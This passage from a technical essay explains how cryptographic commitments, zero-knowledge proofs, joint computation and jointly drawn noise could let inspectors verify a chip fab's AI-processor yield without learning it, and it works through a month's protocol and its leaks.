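which is a commitment to the sum of the two entries. The inspector can multiply all the fab's commitments together. The fab then reveals only the total of the *m*s, which should be 269,600, and the total of the *r*s. If the numbers fit, the total is right, and the inspector still doesn't know which dies passed.

The fab could still cheat by setting one entry to −22,450, which would make the total too low by the number of dies it wanted to hide. To prevent this, the fab attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each commitment, showing that the entry is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. In outline, the fab has to answer an unpredictable challenge, which it can do reliably only if the entry is 0 or 1. The answer reveals nothing else, because someone who chose the challenge in advance could have produced an equally convincing answer without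 knowing the entry.

The number of commitments would still reveal the number of dies, so the fab pads the list with blank entries up to an agreed length. With 900,000 entries, the inspectorate would learn only that the yield was at least 30 per cent. But the fab could also hide real dies among the blanks, so it needs a second hidden mark for each entry, 1 for a real die and 0 for a blank, and a proof that the number of real entries equals 60 times the number of finished wafers.

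All this takes little computing or storage. If each mark took a millisecond of computing and 200 bytes, both assumed figures, the month's 1.8 million marks would take half an hour on one processor core and fill 360 megabytes. Writing the software and persuading suspicious governments that it was correct would take far more work than running it.

### Calculating with figures that nobody shares

Some useful checks need data from more than one company. In joint computation, also called multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from their private figures without showing those figures to one another.

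Suppose three fabs want to know their average number of killer defects per 1,000 square centimetres. The first has 100 and splits this into three random-looking pieces that add up to 100, say 37, 215 and −152. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. The other fabs do the same with their figures, 90 and 80. Each fab adds the pieces it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 270, so the average is 90, and no fab has seen another's figure.

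An average like this would give inspectors a benchmark for judging a claimed defect density, but with so few advanced fabs, it would do little to hide each fab's figure. If one company owned two of the three fabs, it could use its own figures to work out the third.

A more promising use is the earlier comparison between a phone chip and an AI processor made on the same line. The processor has eight times the area, so at the same defect density the Poisson model gives

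yield of the processor = (yield of the phone chip)⁸

The phone chip's customer knows that 91.4 per cent of its chips work, and the fab claims a yield of 44.9 per cent for the processor. A joint computation would raise 0.914 to the eighth power, which gives 48.7 per cent, and report only that this result disagrees with the fab's claim.

Here the cryptography keeps both yields secret, but the comparison still fails if one design is more vulnerable to defects than the other, or if the fab and its customer agree on a false figure. Encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it would let a single computer do the same work, with the same limits.

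### One month under a protocol

For the example fab's 600,000 dies, the pieces could fit together like this:

1. A sealed counter at the end of the line counts the finished wafers. It publishes a signed commitment to the number, 10,000, but not the number itself.
2. The fab lists every die under a random label, with its test result and, if it failed, the reason. It adds 300,000 blank entries and commits to the whole list.
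3. The fab proves that the list contains 269,600 good dies, that the real entries equal 60 times the counter's hidden number, and that no die appears twice.
4. The fab and the inspectorate each contribute a secret random number, fixed beforehand by a commitment. Together the two numbers select 150 rejects. The fab opens those records and proves that they are the ones selected, without revealing how many rejects there are.
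5. Inspectors at the reject store collect the 150 dies and retest them. They question the fab if seven or more work.

A similar list would account for the 600 wafers that the fab started but did not finish. The inspectorate would see the proofs and a few sampled records for these wafers.

| Entries | Number fixed by the fab | What the inspectorate learns |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 10,000 | That the list agrees with the sealed counter |
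| Good dies | 269,600 | The total |
| Rejects | 330,400 | The records of 150, and how many of those work |
| Blanks | 300,000 | Nothing |

Suppose that 22,450 of the rejects really work. The fab's false entries would still satisfy every proof in step 3, because the proofs check only that the entries are 0s and 1s and that they add up. Only the retest in step 5 uses data that the fab didn't supply, and with the error rates assumed earlier it would catch this fraud 97 per cent of the time. The inspectorate could have the testers sign each result as they produce it, but then it would have to trust the testers' software and the pass mark.

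The random numbers that choose the sample come from both sides and are fixed after the fab commits to its list, so the fab gets only one attempt. If a program instead chose the sample from the fab's own commitment, the fab could rearrange its list until the choice suited it. A fraud that escapes 3 per cent of the time would escape, on average, once in about 33 arrangements, which a computer could try quickly.

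The scheme also depends on the sealed counter. If the fab could route wafers past it, the proofs would still balance, but for the wrong number of wafers. The parties would need cameras on the line and the same random choice of machines as for the sealed computer.

#### Leaks outside the mathematics

Sequential serial numbers could reveal the yield. If the fab numbered its wafers from 1 to 10,000 instead of using random labels, the highest number among the 150 sampled dies would probably be close to 10,000. An analyst could estimate the total to within about 70 wafers, and so the yield to within about 0.3 percentage points. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way during the Second World War. The identifiers burned into the dies pose the same risk, so the fab would have to assign lot numbers at random or keep the readings inside the tester.

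The reject store could also reveal the yield. If the rejects stay on their original frames, the gaps on each frame show how many good dies that wafer had. An inspector who glanced at 150 frames while collecting the sample could estimate the fab's yield to within about a percentage point. To prevent this, the fab's staff could cover the rest of each frame while a camera recorded them lifting out the chosen die, but then the inspector couldn't compare the gaps with the test map.

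### Repeated questions and added noise

Yes-or-no answers can disclose the yield if the inspectorate gets enough of them. If it knows that the yield is between 30 and 60 per cent and can ask whether it is above any value it chooses, it can ask about 45, then about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after eight answers it is about a tenth of a percentage point wide. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit their number, which would frustrate an inspector following up a suspicion.

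Page's test needs some measure of yield every month. A joint computation could run the test on the exact yields, with the settings fixed beforehand, and release only the alarm. More simply, the fab could add a random amount, or noise, to its yield each month and publish the result. Both sides would have to draw the noise together, as they do the sample, because a fab that chose it alone could pick an amount that hid its fraud.

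Noise makes hidden dies harder to notice. In the earlier example, chance alone gave the monthly number of good dies a standard deviation of 1,500. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point is equivalent to 6,000 dies. Since the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is

√(1,500² + 6,000²) ≈ 6,200

Under the usual 3.29-standard-deviation rule, the smallest monthly loss an inspector could reliably detect rises from about 5,000 dies to about 20,000, almost as many as the 22,000 that the false defect density frees each month. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels, assuming the inspector knows the fab's true long-run yield.

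| Noise added each month (standard deviation) | Smallest detectable loss in a month | Over a year | A competitor's error in the average yield after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 dies | 17,000 dies | None |
| 0.5 points | 11,000 dies | 38,000 dies | 0.14 points |
| 1 point | 20,000 dies | 70,000 dies | 0.29 points |
| 3 points | 59,000 dies | 206,000 dies | 0.87 points |

The last two columns rise together because inspectors and competitors both average the published figures. A year of reports with 1 point of noise lets the inspector detect a loss of 70,000 dies, and lets a competitor work out the fab's average yield to within about 0.3 points. If the fab added the same secret amount every month, averaging would never reveal its yield, but an inspector could not distinguish that amount from good dies the fab had been hiding since its first day.
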